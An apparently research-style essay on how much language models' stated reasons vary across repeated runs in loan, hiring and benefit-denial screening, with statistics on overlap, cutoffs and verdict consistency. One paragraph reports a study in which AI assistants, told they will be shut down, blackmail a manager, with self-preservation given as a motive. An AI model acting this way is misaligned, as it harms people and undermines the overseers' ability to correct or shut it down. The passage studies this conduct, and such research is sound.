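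Overlap depended heavily on the kind of entity. It was highest for known attackers and for governments and other geopolitical actors, where the number of well-known names is limited. It was close to zero for security products and techniques, which are far more numerous. For most kinds of entity, new names were still appearing at a steady rate by the tenth report.

These low figures owe much to the size of the web. Each report cited about 79 pages. Two random draws of 79 pages from a pool of 4,000 would overlap by about 0.01, so the result is roughly what one would expect if the pool of usable pages were very large. A screening model that picked three of a loan file's dozen relevant facts at random on every run would have no consistent reasons, yet its average Jaccard overlap would be 0.16, higher than the research agent's 0.12 for entities.

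The agent also ran a new web search for each report, so the study could not separate differences in what the agent found from differences in what it wrote. A screening model, by contrast, receives the same file every time. The pattern across kinds of entity still carries over, so reasons should vary more when a file contains more facts to cite.

### Whether a fixed verdict would steady the reasons

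None of these tasks requires a model to justify a verdict that stays the same. Extracting issues from a judgment and searching the web differ from explaining a rejection, and in the probability study the answer changed along with the explanation. This is a serious objection, because a verdict limits which reasons a model can give. A model that has returned "reject" has to cite facts that count against the applicant, and the invented loan file contains only four.

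The objection only partly undermines the court study. Its expert matched reasons by content, so the two runs can't have differed only in wording, which refutes the claim that only the wording ever changes. The text also included the court's decision on both runs, so the reasons had to support the same outcome each time. The task resembles screening in that it has a fixed document, a known outcome and a short list of grounds.

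The amount of disagreement found in the court study transfers less well to screening. A judgment runs to several pages and can contain many references, which gives two runs more room to differ than a loan file does. But the court has already written down its reasons, so the model only has to find them, while a screening model has to work out its own. The first difference would make the reasons vary less in screening than in the court study, the second would make them vary more, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

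*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) comes closer to holding the verdict fixed, because ordinary software applies the rules and denies the request, and the model only explains the denial. The rules in the main experiment cover food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. Twenty models explained each denial five times, the open ones at temperature 0.8. Arunkumar averaged over the five explanations and did not compare them with one another.

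A smaller test in the same paper does allow a rough comparison. It uses 100 requests by AI agents that an invented security gateway had blocked, each for two to four reasons that would have sufficed alone. For each request, Arunkumar measured how far a model's explanations concentrated on one reason:

concentration = 1 − H / H_max, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is reason i's share of all mentions, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the mentions are spread evenly. The score is 1 if a model always gives the same single reason and 0 if it mentions all the valid reasons equally often. With only a few explanations per request, even reasons picked at random look somewhat concentrated, so the table also includes the score for random choice. In this version of the test, the prompt included a statement that the order of the rules had no meaning.

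| Model | Explanations with two or more reasons | Concentration | Concentration under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 14B | 91% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The first two rows show that stated reasons can change even when the verdict doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.52, and no request can score above 1, so it stuck to a single reason on at most 52% of requests. It named two or more reasons in 20% of its explanations. Even if all of those explanations fell on the same fifth of requests and repeated the same list each time, the reasons still changed on at least 28% of requests. By the same reasoning, they changed on at least 22% of requests for Gemma 3 12B. The true shares could be much higher. However, both models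 favoured one reason more than random choice would.

A low score does not always mean that the reasons change. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to 0 because it listed several valid reasons almost every time, which spread the mentions evenly across them. Any report of how much a model's reasons vary therefore has to include how many reasons it gives.

This test applies well to a lender whose scoring software rejects applicants and whose language model only writes the letters. It applies less directly to a model that makes the decision itself, since that model may tend to cite the facts that drove its decision. Every blocked request in the test also had at least two sufficient reasons, so the model could always switch to another true one. It would have far less choice if an applicant had a single obvious problem.

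## The view that several reasons fit the verdict and each run names some of them

A model can cite different reasons on every run and be right each time. If the applicant in the invented loan file also had an unpaid phone bill and had requested a large loan for her income, she would fail on six counts. Two rationales that each named three of those counts could overlap little or not at all, and both could be true. On this view, an auditor who reads one rationale has a true but partial list of the reasons.

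In Arunkumar's gateway test, a task similar to screening, there were also several valid reasons for blocking each blocked request. When the prompt asked for every rule that applied, the share of explanations with two or more reasons rose from 20% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34% to 71% for Gemma 3 12B. So both models could usually find more reasons but left them out by default.

### Choosing three reasons out of six

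There are 20 ways to choose three reasons from six. If each run picks one of these sets at random, two runs compare as follows.

| Reasons in common | Probability | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 |

If six reasons fit the verdict and each run names three of them at random, two runs will match exactly 5% of the time and share no reasons another 5%. Measuring overlap as the number of shared reasons divided by the number of distinct reasons the two runs name, the mean is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.365. An auditor who measured this might conclude that the model had no consistent reasons, although every run draws from the same six.

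More runs would correct that impression. Each run has a 50% chance of naming any given reason, so five runs together have an 82% chance of naming all six. Once all six have been named, later runs add nothing new. Google's research agent, by contrast, was still adding new names in its tenth report.

The expected overlap depends heavily on how many valid reasons the file offers.

| Valid reasons in the file | Mean Jaccard overlap | Two runs match exactly | Two runs share nothing |
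|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.365 | 5% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.164 | 0.5% | 38% |

A low overlap may therefore reflect a very weak application and not an erratic model.

However, equal chances are an extreme assumption. If every run cites the debt payments and picks its other two reasons at random from the remaining five, the mean overlap rises to 0.46. Real models do seem to name some reasons more often than others, and these are often the same across models. In the gateway test, Arunkumar compared the reason that each model named most often for each request. Any two of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B had the same top reason for 73% to 82% of requests, against 37% to 43% if each had chosen at random. All five open models most often named a rule against writing data to unknown domains. Arunkumar also moved that rule and the next most popular one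 to the middle of the list, and the three models checked still named these two most often.

### The Rashomon effect

When one outcome has many equally good accounts, researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting versions of the same killing. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into modelling in 2001 to describe sets of models that fit the same data about equally well (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, *Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025).

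Ganesh and colleagues place two models in the same Rashomon set if they perform alike, within a chosen tolerance, on every measure that matters for selecting a model. The models show multiplicity if they also differ by more than some tolerance in another respect, such as the explanations they give. The definition applies to repeated runs if "performing alike" means returning the same verdict and the difference is measured as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between the runs' stated reasons. Unlike the accounts in the film Rashomon, though, rationales that each name three of six real weaknesses do not contradict one another.

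In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs, trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores with low error, and estimated how much each input contributed. All five models ranked the number of credit inquiries first and the length of credit history second, as the formula does. Three also matched the formula in ranking the share of available credit in use third, while the other two ranked missed payments third. A letter naming the top three factors would therefore differ in one reason depending on which model the lender had trained.

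### Whether uncited factors matter as much as cited ones

The three-of-six argument assumes that the reasons a rationale leaves out are about as good as the ones it includes. Pawar and colleagues tested this by altering the inputs and recording the effect on the decision. They used eight models or model settings on 100 client profiles and 100 risky prompts.

They gave each factor two scores. Necessity is the share of trials in which changing only that factor changed the decision. In the advisor task, the researchers replaced the client's value with the most different valid one, for example changing the bottom income band to the top one, and submitted the altered profile three times. Sufficiency is the share of trials in which the factor alone preserved the decision. To measure it in the advisor task, they kept one field, marked the other 17 as unknown, and checked whether the model still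 recommended the same advisor. For the prompts, they deleted one risky passage to measure necessity and all but one to measure sufficiency. Any change in the risk score counted as a changed decision.

They then compared the weakest of the three cited factors with the strongest uncited one.

| An uncited factor scored higher on | Advisor recommendation | Prompt-risk scoring |
|---|---|---|
| necessity | 57.6% of cases | 25.8% |
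| sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Cited and uncited factors were even closer when compared as sets. In the advisor task, the three cited factors had a mean necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited factors. Mean sufficiency was 0.264 for the cited factors and 0.261 for the uncited ones. On average, then, about six factors had similar influence on a recommendation, and the model named three of them.

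The comparison favours the uncited factors because the researchers picked the three with the highest measured scores out of 15. Each factor had only three trials, so some will score high by luck.

The number of available factors also explains much of the difference between the tasks. If each factor has an even chance of changing the decision and the model cites three at random, at least one cited factor will have no effect in seven cases out of eight. A client profile leaves 15 fields uncited, and at least one of those will almost certainly have an effect. An uncited factor will therefore change the decision when a cited one doesn't in about seven cases out of eight. A prompt has only three or four risky passages, so it usually leaves one uncited or none. The same outcome then occurs 44% of the time with one uncited passage and never with none. The fall in the necessity rate from 57.6% to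 25.8% is therefore about what fewer alternatives would produce, and it doesn't show that models choose their reasons better when they judge risk.

However, models cited a client field more often when its mean necessity was higher, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 18 fields, so their choice of reasons is not random. Some omissions also look like poor selection rather than a harmless choice among equally good reasons. For GPT-5.4 in the advisor task, the share of responses that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at high reasoning effort.

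The scores also show that the advisor task differs from a weak loan application. If each of six weaknesses is enough for a rejection, fixing one leaves five others and the verdict doesn't change. Every weakness then has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Arunkumar makes the same point about denials with several independent reasons. The advisor task was closer to the opposite. Changing one field often changed the recommended advisor, but one field alone seldom reproduced the recommendation. The choice among 13 advisors depended on several factors together. This supports the claim that more factors matter than appear in a rationale, but not the claim that each would have been enough on its own.

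These models also did not list a fresh selection of factors on each run. Three factors drawn at random from six, in random order, would give a positional instability of 0.83, far above the 0.235 that Pawar and colleagues measured with the fixed list at temperature 0. Their experiments give more support to the claim that several reasons fit the verdict than to the claim that each run names different ones.

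### Which stated reasons move a hiring decision

The résumé experiments in *Thought Branches* measured the effect of reasons as the model wrote them, in a real screening task. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. For each résumé and candidate name, the researchers generated 500 reasoning texts. They cut each text off at every sentence in turn and had the model write a new ending from there. They then computed the effect of each cluster of similar sentences:

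effect = P(yes, given the text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes, given the text just before it)

The figures below are averages for single résumés, in percentage points.

| Content of the sentence | Change in the chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| the question is only whether to interview him | +7.5 |
| he has managed migrations, vendors and technical projects | +3.7 |
| he may be too senior | −2.7 |
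| he is a managing member and chief technology officer | −3.4 |
| he speaks English and Spanish | −5.9 |

Most effects were much smaller than these. A sentence giving only the candidate's name, which is irrelevant to his fitness for the job, moved the result by between −2.6 and +1.5 points on five résumés, so effects of one or two points could be noise. This may explain an inconsistency in the paper, which reports that describing a candidate as overqualified encourages a "no", although on four résumés, suggesting he might be overqualified raised the chance of an interview by about one point.

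The results fit the idea that many considerations each have a small influence on a decision. But the verdict varied on these prompts, so a small influence could change it. On a firm rejection, every sentence might have an effect near zero because no single sentence could change the verdict. The cited shortcomings could still be relevant, just as the six weaknesses in the loan file can be relevant despite having a necessity of 0.

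### Two hundred versions of one classifier

Two Belgian studies held the verdict fixed but varied the model's training rather than the sampling of its answers. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained the French model CamemBERT 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training texts and other chance elements. Their accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the researchers also examined subsets whose accuracies did not differ significantly.

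The explanations were relevance scores for each word, which a separate method produced by tracing each classification back through the network, rather than written rationales. For two short news texts, the correlations between the scores of versions that gave the same label were about 0.15 and 0.39, where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means random ones. In one example, three versions correctly classified a text as news, but two relied mostly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third relied on nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union".

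Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, looked for conditions that make explanations more stable. They again trained 200 versions per task, selected versions of similar accuracy and used only texts that all the selected versions classified the same way. In one artificial task, sentences in one class contained "John" and those in the other contained "James". The explanations were almost identical across versions because one word decided the label. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, stability in that class fell to about 0.7.

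This 0.7 isn't directly comparable with the much lower correlations reported earlier, because Loncour and colleagues correlated each version's scores with the average of the others, and averaging reduces noise. If every pair among 100 versions correlates at 0.15, each version correlates with the average of the rest at about 0.38. A stability of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5.

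The difference was larger between two realistic tasks. Classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics gave more stable explanations than separating news from opinion, probably because the two sciences use more distinctive vocabulary.

These figures compare 200 trained versions of a model, so they don't measure how much the rationales from a lender's single model vary between runs. They do show that equally accurate models can agree on a verdict but have different explanations for it. They also suggest that stated reasons might be steadiest when an application has one glaring problem, as in the "John" class. Reasons for rejecting someone who lacks relevant experience might vary more because, as in the class without a marker, there is no single passage in the file to cite.

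### A reason can fit the file and have had no effect

The three-of-six argument shows that differing rationales can all be true of the applicant, but not that any of them explains the verdict. A model might reject her because of something it never mentions, then draw its explanation from six real weaknesses. In prompt-risk scoring, Pawar and colleagues found that models cited jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules), when present, more often than any other risk, but that harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the score.

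*Thought Branches* reports a starker case, though in a setting far from screening. In an invented office scenario, an AI assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail, then regenerated each text 100 times from every sentence. Some sentences gave self-preservation as a motive, but removing that idea entirely barely changed the mix of outcomes (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change). The researchers suggest that such sentences work more as rationalisations than as causes.

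In a test closer to screening, they compared identical résumés under names stereotypical of Black women and White men. Sentences in the models' reasoning that favoured or harmed a candidate appeared at different rates for the two groups. On average, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the effect of the name on the decision, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Models hardly ever mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. Each cited reason can therefore be true of the résumé while an unmentioned factor influences which reasons the model cites. An auditor who dismissed the variation as a random choice among valid reasons would miss that influence.

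### What one rationale costs the person who reads it

An auditor can collect twenty rationales, but an applicant gets only one and may act on it. Arunkumar's main experiment, on denials under benefit and access rules, measured the harm that can result. In one constructed case, a family applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma 4 12B correctly cited the assets as a reason for the denial but did not mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

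Such cases are common under these rules. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the denials that had several reasons would have stood if any single correct reason had been removed. In the seventh system, the reasons shared one fact, so changing that fact removed all of them.

The loan applicant would face the same difficulty if each of her six weaknesses were enough for a rejection. Even if every letter named only problems she had not yet fixed, she would need two rounds of repairs at three reasons per letter, and six rounds at one. US lending rules do not prevent this, since Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal and, according to official guidance, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. As Arunkumar notes, a notice can follow that guidance and still leave out reasons that would cause the next application to be rejected.

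Variation between runs does much less harm if the weaknesses add up. Suppose each one takes ten points off her credit score and she is 25 points short. Fixing any three is then enough, so any rationale that names three gives her workable advice. The harm therefore depends on how the decision combines the reasons, and when a language model makes the decision, the lender may not know how it does that. Advice can also become outdated, as Ganesh and colleagues point out, because lenders and others regularly update their models, and changes that would satisfy one model often fail with another equally good one.

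Arunkumar measured how often an explanation cited enough facts that changing them could reverse the denial. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences. The small open models had 8 to 21 billion parameters, and the frontier group included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models, default prompt | Small open models, asked for every rule | Frontier models, default prompt |
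|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

When there were two or three reasons, the frontier models nearly always named enough of them, so a person who reads a single explanation from a strong current model may miss little. The risk grows with the number of independent reasons, even for these models. Asking for every rule helped the small models considerably, but when there were four or more reasons, most of their explanations still didn't tell the applicant how to reverse the decision.

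## How often the verdict holds, and how to compare only the runs that share it

In June 2026 the blogger Dan Kinsky submitted one résumé 100 times to an open-source screening tool from HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers. According to Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026), the first four scores were 90, 74, 88 and 83, and all 100 were between 66 and 99. An employer with a cutoff of 65 would have passed the candidate in every run, while one with a cutoff of 85 would have rejected the candidate in 65 of them.

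Whether a verdict holds can therefore depend on a number the employer picks. That number also determines which runs a researcher may compare when looking for changes in the reasons.

### Where the spread in scores came from

For each résumé, the tool makes six calls to a language model to extract the contents, one each for sections such as work history, skills and projects. The software then adds information from the candidate's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a further pass scores the result. If an extraction call drops a project, the scoring pass does not receive it. Some of the spread may therefore come from differences in extraction rather than in scoring.

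Taylor Sullivan of Workera, which sells skills assessments, reports in *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug* that technical skills scored 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs and experience scored 25 out of 25 in all of them. Nearly all of the 33-point spread in total scores must therefore come from the 65 points for open-source work and personal projects, along with bonuses and deductions. Scoring those projects requires judging whether they are complex or well built, while technical skills can be checked against a list.

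Each run also produces something close to a rationale. The tool's documentation, interviewstreet's *Hiring Agent*, lists "evidence" as an output alongside the category scores. Sullivan and Pinggy discuss only the scores, so their accounts don't show whether the evidence changed too. Comparing the evidence across runs would be a good test on a real screening task. All 100 runs share a verdict at a cutoff of 65, so a researcher could code the evidence and compute the overlap without discarding any runs.

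### What a cutoff does to the verdict

If a share p of runs pass, two new runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Sullivan calls this decision consistency and recommends basing any pass mark on it.

| Model and cutoff | Runs that pass | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Default model, cutoff 65 | 100% | 100% |
| Default model, cutoff 85 | 35% | 55% |
| Stronger model, cutoff 60 | 72% | 60% |

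At a cutoff of 85, two runs agree on the verdict for this résumé only slightly more often than two tosses of a fair coin, which agree 50% of the time. The last row comes from a second test, in which Kinsky switched to a stronger model. Sullivan reports that the spread narrowed, but 28% of the scores fell below 60, while none of the default model's scores did. The stronger model evidently scored the résumé lower, and a cutoff chosen for one model would not suit the other.

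A Hacker News user who identifies himself as HackerRank's chief technology officer and the tool's author, sp2hari (2026), disputes that anyone uses the tool in this way. He wrote that the company doesn't use it for its open roles and that its customers don't rely on it. He says he built it to rank the 50,000 to 60,000 internship applications that HackerRank receives each year. The default model, gemma3:4b, is for demonstration and is small enough to run on a laptop, while real applications go to a large Gemini model. He expected the scores to vary, so he kept the cutoff as low as 10 or 20.

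A low cutoff makes the verdict more consistent. Pinggy quotes six consecutive scores from the tool's issue tracker: 27, 34, 32, 34, 34 and 30. All six pass at a cutoff of 20, but only three pass at 33.

The more a candidate's scores vary, the further their average must be from the cutoff for the verdict to hold reliably. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 points, which is plausible for scores between 66 and 99. The verdict then holds in at least 95% of runs only if the average is about 15 points or more from the cutoff (1.645 × 9). With a cutoff of 85, everyone who averages between 70 and 100 is too close, and that could easily be most of the serious applicants.

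Sullivan proposes scoring each résumé several times and using the mean, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Nine runs would cut the standard deviation from 9 to 3 and the unsafe zone from 15 points on either side to 5. But the employer then has one verdict and nine rationales, and averaging doesn't determine which rationales go with the verdict. If the mean is 86 and the candidate passes, a rationale from a run that scored 74 may well support rejection.

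### Asking for a verdict and deriving one from a score

A model can also return "shortlist" or "reject" directly, and these verdicts may differ from those that a cutoff on its scores would produce. In their hiring audit, Roy, Majumdar and Deb collected both scores and direct verdicts from four open models. For each model, they looked for the cutoff that best reproduced its direct verdicts. They measured this by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of shortlisted cases that the cutoff passes and the share of rejected cases that it rejects.

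| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |

For the last two models, even the best cutoff gets roughly one case in five wrong on this measure. Researchers who compare only runs with the same verdict therefore need to specify which procedure they used to determine it, because the two procedures would group the runs differently.

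The table also shows why MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of the résumé for the backend engineering job. Even the lowest mean score, 59.5, exceeds the model's cutoff of 53. Under a cutoff of 73, which suits DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the version with extra qualifications would normally pass.

Two applicants can get the same direct verdict from assessments that weigh their missing qualifications quite differently. Roy and colleagues estimated how much each qualification affected the outcome in 56 combinations of job and model. In 39 combinations, the score depended detectably on which required qualification was missing, but the shortlisting decision did in only 15. Repeated runs on one applicant could also reach the same verdict through different assessments, though the audit did not compare the reasons across identical runs.

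Repeated runs also matter for assessing fairness. After Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications from a résumé for an IT job, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Both versions had scored 85 before the removal. The surnames differ in their association with caste, and the model's best cutoff of 73 lies between the two lower scores. Across the whole sample, however, the researchers found no significant link between surname category and score. The 23-point gap could reflect the name or chance, and only repeated runs under each name could show which.

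### Repeatability across many applicants

Kinsky's test covers one résumé, so it can't show whether the tool still separates strong applicants from weak ones. To find out, researchers score many résumés several times each and compute the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in its simplest form is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between applicants:

ICC = variance between applicants / (variance between applicants + variance between runs)

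The ratio is 1 if every résumé gets the same score on each run and the résumés differ. It approaches 0 as chance variation between runs grows much larger than the differences between résumés. Sullivan defines reliability in the same terms but goes too far in concluding that Kinsky's test found none. The test used a single résumé, so the variance between applicants was zero by design, and the ratio would be zero even for a tool whose scores varied by one point.

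An employer screening similar candidates will get less repeatable rankings than one screening a more varied pool, even if the tool's run-to-run noise is the same. If run-to-run scores have a standard deviation of 9 and applicants' average scores have a standard deviation of 18, the ICC is 324 / (324 + 81), or 0.80. If the applicants' averages also have a standard deviation of 9, the ICC drops to 0.50.

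Even with an ICC of 0.80, 20% of applicants would get different verdicts in two runs if both kinds of variation were normally distributed and the cutoff passed half of the applicants. Under these assumptions, the share is arccos(ICC) / π, which gives 33% for an ICC of 0.50.

A very low cutoff avoids most of these reversals. If each run rejects only 2% of applicants, two runs will agree on at least 96% of applicants, even if they reject entirely different people. In that case, everyone rejected in one run would have passed in the other. A study of rejection letters therefore needs to measure how often rejections repeat, because high overall agreement doesn't guarantee that they do.

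An employer who ranks applicants needs a different kind of stability from one who applies a cutoff. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) takes a distinction from an earlier audit of hiring tools. Locational stability means that a résumé gets the same score again, and rank-order stability means that applicants keep their relative positions. If every score falls by five points in the second round, the order stays the same, but some verdicts at a fixed cutoff change. HackerRank's low cutoff protects applicants against rejection by chance, but it doesn't stabilize the order in which a recruiter reads their résumés.

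A verdict can also hold because the model gives it to everybody. Webster describes tools that look free of bias only because they barely distinguish between candidates. HackerRank's tool, for example, gave both a principal engineer and an intern 25 out of 25 for experience. In a milder case, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a backend engineer who lacked three required qualifications. Rationales for such verdicts may vary a great deal, because no fact in the file has to justify the result. Before treating a steady verdict as a sign of a clear case, researchers should check that the model returns the opposite verdict for clearly different files.

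### Comparing only the runs that agree

Conditioning on the modal verdict means comparing only the runs that returned the most common verdict. Suppose that 17 of 20 runs reject a loan applicant and three approve her. Twelve of the rejections cite her missed payment, and no approval does. The missed payment's mention rate is 12/20, or 60%, over all runs and 12/17, or 71%, among rejections.

The two rates follow a simple relation:

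overall rate = share of modal runs × rate among them + share of other runs × rate among those

Here that is 0.85 × 71% + 0.15 × 0%, or 60%. The correction matters most for reasons that appear with only one verdict. If two of the three approvals had also mentioned the missed payment, the overall rate would have been 70%, almost the same as the 71% among rejections.

Overlap also needs to be restricted to the runs that returned the modal verdict. The conditioned overlap is the average Jaccard overlap over all pairs of these runs, and n runs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

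A few dissenting runs can considerably lower the average overlap in reasons across all pairs of runs. Suppose 17 of 20 runs reject the case and three approve it. Of the 190 pairs, 136 join two rejections, three join two approvals, and 51 join a rejection with an approval. If pairs with the same verdict overlap by 0.5 on average and mixed pairs share nothing, the average over all pairs is 139 × 0.5 / 190, or about 0.37. That figure understates how consistent the reasons are among runs that reach the same verdict.

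The proportion of pairs that share a verdict is also the decision consistency that Sullivan recommends, apart from a small correction for the finite number of runs. For Kinsky's résumé, it would be 55% at a cutoff of 85, so nearly half of all pairs would compare an argument for the candidate with an argument against.

Researchers have to code the stated reasons before comparing them, using one list of reasons for both verdicts. They also have to decide how to code a fact that is used to support opposite conclusions. For example, a rejection may cite the applicant's eight months in her job as too short, while an approval mentions the eight months and adds that she has worked in the same trade for years. These rationales overlap if the coder records only the factor, but not if the coder also records whether it counted for or against her. Recording both shows whether the model cited different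 facts or weighed the same facts differently. This matters less when comparing runs with the same verdict, but it still helps identify a rejection that mentions a strength before listing the problems.

### When the reasons come before the verdict

The meaning of the conditioned figures depends on whether the model writes its verdict or its reasons first. If the verdict comes first, everything after "reject" depends only on the prompt and the text so far. The researcher can then start every answer with "reject" and let the model continue. These continuations follow the same distribution as the rationales in runs where the model wrote "reject" itself, and no runs have to be discarded. This works only if the software allows a preset opening and the model does no hidden reasoning beforehand.

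If the model gives its reasons before its verdict, the reasons help determine the verdict, so keeping only the rejections selects runs by their reasons. Suppose that a model mentions a missed payment in half of its runs. It rejects the applicant in 95% of those runs and in 75% of the others, or 85% overall. The model then mentions the missed payment in 56% of rejections (0.475 / 0.85) and 17% of approvals (0.025 / 0.15), and neither rate matches the 50% across all runs.

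All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A rejected applicant who wonders whether another rejection letter would have mentioned the missed payment needs the 56%. An auditor who wants to know how often the model mentions the missed payment, whatever the verdict, needs the 50%. The gap between 56% and 17% shows that the reason and the verdict are correlated, though in real data the gap alone could not prove that one caused the other.

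Stating the verdict in the prompt, as Arunkumar did, would also keep it the same across runs, but the reasons may vary by a different amount when the model explains a rejection it did not make.

### Borderline cases lose runs

Comparing only the runs that share a verdict discards the most data in cases where the verdict varies most. The table gives the expected result of 20 runs, with the standard error for a reason that half of the retained runs cite.

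| Share of the most common verdict | Runs kept | Pairs left to compare | Standard error of the mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 190 | 11 points |
| 85% | 17 | 136 | 12 points |
| 65% | 13 | 78 | 14 points |
| 55% | 11 | 55 | 15 points |

Comparing only the runs that share a verdict reduces precision modestly, and more runs can make up for the loss. To keep 20 runs on average, a researcher needs to submit the case about 24 times if 85% of runs share the verdict, and about 36 times if 55% do.

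Near an even split, the researcher also has a real chance of picking the wrong verdict. If the model rejects a file 55% of the time, about 25% of 20-run samples will contain more approvals than rejections, and another 16% will be tied. When approvals outnumber rejections, the researcher would study the reasons for approval and mistake approval for the model's usual verdict. It is safer to compute the overlap among rejections and among approvals separately and report both. The borderline résumé prompts in *Thought Branches* would suit this method well, because both groups are large.

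Averaging within each case first, and then across cases, gives every applicant equal weight. Pooling the pairs from all cases would bring the imbalance back, because a unanimous case contributes 190 pairs and an 11–9 case contributes only 55 from its majority verdict. The unanimous case would then count more than three times as much.

### Keeping only unanimous cases

A stricter design keeps only the cases where every run gave the same verdict. This removes the need to choose a modal verdict, but the share of cases dropped depends heavily on the number of runs.

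| Share of the most common verdict | Unanimous in 3 runs | Unanimous in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 82% |
| 85% | 62% | 4% |
| 65% | 32% | 0.02% |

With three runs per case, the filter keeps many cases with unstable verdicts. Kinsky's résumé, at a cutoff of 85, would get the same verdict in all three runs about a third of the time. With 20 runs, the filter keeps almost only cases where the verdict hardly ever changes. Two studies described as holding the verdict fixed may therefore cover quite different applicants.

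The easy cases that remain could make the reasons look either more or less stable than they are elsewhere. One applicant may fail because of a single glaring problem, such as a missing professional licence, which every rationale will probably cite. Another may fail on six counts, and rationales that each name three of them at random would overlap by only 0.365 on average. The model would reject both applicants on all 20 runs. In a sample of unanimous rejections with equal numbers of each kind, the mean overlap would be about 0.68, and it would shift with the mix of applicants even if the model stayed the same.

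Borderline applicants may differ from both. Their files contain both strengths and weaknesses, so there are fewer strong grounds for rejecting them, and a rejection may depend on how the model weighs the two. Results from unanimous cases can't show how stable the reasons for those rejections are. Researchers can keep borderline files in the study by reporting the conditioned overlap and the number of cases in bands, such as modal shares of 100%, 80–99% and below 80%.

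## How the variation depends on temperature, model and task

Two studies that hold the verdict fixed in the same way can still report very different overlap in reasons if their temperatures, models or questions differ. Most experiments on these factors measure verdicts or text rather than reasons.

### Temperature and the verdict

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 876 requests five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The task resembles screening because the model decides which requests to answer, but the study measures only verdicts, not stated reasons.

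Stability here is the share of the five runs that received the most common label. Averaged over all requests and models, it fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

| Model | Mean stability at 0 | Mean stability at 1 | Requests with differing labels at 0 | Requests with differing labels at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.986 | 0.964 | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.926 | 5.1% | 23.6% |
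| Qwen3 8B | 0.967 | 0.945 | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.972 | 0.932 | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The same data look less reassuring in the last two columns. Mean stability hardly changes even when many more requests get mixed verdicts, because most requests had no dissenting run and one dissenting run out of five lowers a request's stability by only 0.2. Some of the differing labels are errors by the labelling model. Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 cases for Qwen2.5 at temperature 0 to such errors.

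With Llama 3.1 8B, a study of reasons that keeps only unanimous cases would drop 5% of the cases at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1. The reasons might then look different at the two temperatures partly because the cases differ. Comparing only cases that are unanimous at both temperatures avoids this problem.

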